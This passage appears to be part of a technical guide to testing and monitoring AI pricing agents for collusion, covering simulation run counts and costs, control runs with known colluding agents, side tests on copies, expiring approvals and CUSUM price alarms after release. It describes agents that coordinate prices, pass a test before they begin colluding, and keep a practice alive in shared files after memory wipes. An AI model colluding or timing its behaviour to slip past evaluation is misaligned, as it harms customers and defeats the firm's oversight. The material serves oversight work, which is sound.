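If no harmful runs were allowed, 42 runs per rival would be enough, but many good agents would fail. An agent with a 0.5 percent chance of harm would pass that test only 43 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent under the plan. The tester must choose the rule before the first run, since allowing an extra harmful run afterwards would invalidate the guarantee. A stricter limit of 1 percent would take at least 437 runs per rival, none of them harmful.

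With two sellers in each market, the plan requires about 4.3 million pricing decisions. If both sellers decide at the same time and need two seconds per decision, a run takes about five hours, and many runs can be done in parallel. At one cent per decision, the whole plan costs about €43,000.

Before the main runs, the tester should put agents that are known to collude into the simulator. If they stay competitive, something in the simulated market is preventing collusion, and a clean result for the new agent would be weak evidence that it doesn't collude. Every run must start with its own seeds, and the tester has to reset everything the agents can write to, including shared files and web pages. If a run crashes, the tester keeps it in the analysis as censored and starts a new run from the beginning.

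Every three simulated months, the tester copies the agents and runs side tests on the copies, so that the main runs continue undisturbed. In these tests, the tester forces price cuts and increases, starts the agents at the monopoly price, and pairs them with agents from other runs. The side tests are meant to show whether coordination is forming before prices reach the harmful level, and to explain any harmful run. Their results do not count towards passing or failing.

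An agent that learns slowly can still pass the test before it begins to coordinate. Frick's soft actor-critic sellers were charging close to the competitive price after 10,000 periods, so they would probably pass a one-year test and raise prices later. Approval must therefore expire after a year. The next test has to start from the deployed agent's current weights and memory, because a fresh copy would repeat its harmless first year.

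### What to monitor after release

Simulations run faster than the market, so each month the firm can save the agent's current state and simulate the following six months from there, rather than wait for the annual review. If its model of the market is up to date, the firm may see a problem before customers do.

The firm should repeat the full test when it changes the model, the instructions, the vendor or the amount of history the agent can use. It should also watch for changes it does not control, such as a rival starting to use similar software, reacting much faster or leaving the market. If agents can write to a shared page or exchange files, the firm should monitor those too, because a practice can survive there even after the firm wipes every agent's memory.

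The firm can monitor the prices themselves using the CUSUM method with weekly windows. Suppose 10 percent of weeks would look suspicious under competition and 80 percent under coordination. A suspicious week multiplies the score by 8 and a normal one by 0.22, and the score never starts a week below 1. If the alarm is set at 1,000, four suspicious weeks in a row trigger it. If the weeks are independent, false alarms come at least 1,000 weeks apart on average, but a supply shortage that raises prices for a month could cause one much sooner.

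The firm needs an estimate of the competitive price to decide which weeks are suspicious, and this is harder to get in a real market than in a simulation. It should therefore record its costs, sales and prices, along with the probability the agent assigned to each price, so that an auditor can also calculate regret. If there is an alarm, the firm should go back to a version of the agent saved before prices began to rise, and test the current version before using it again.
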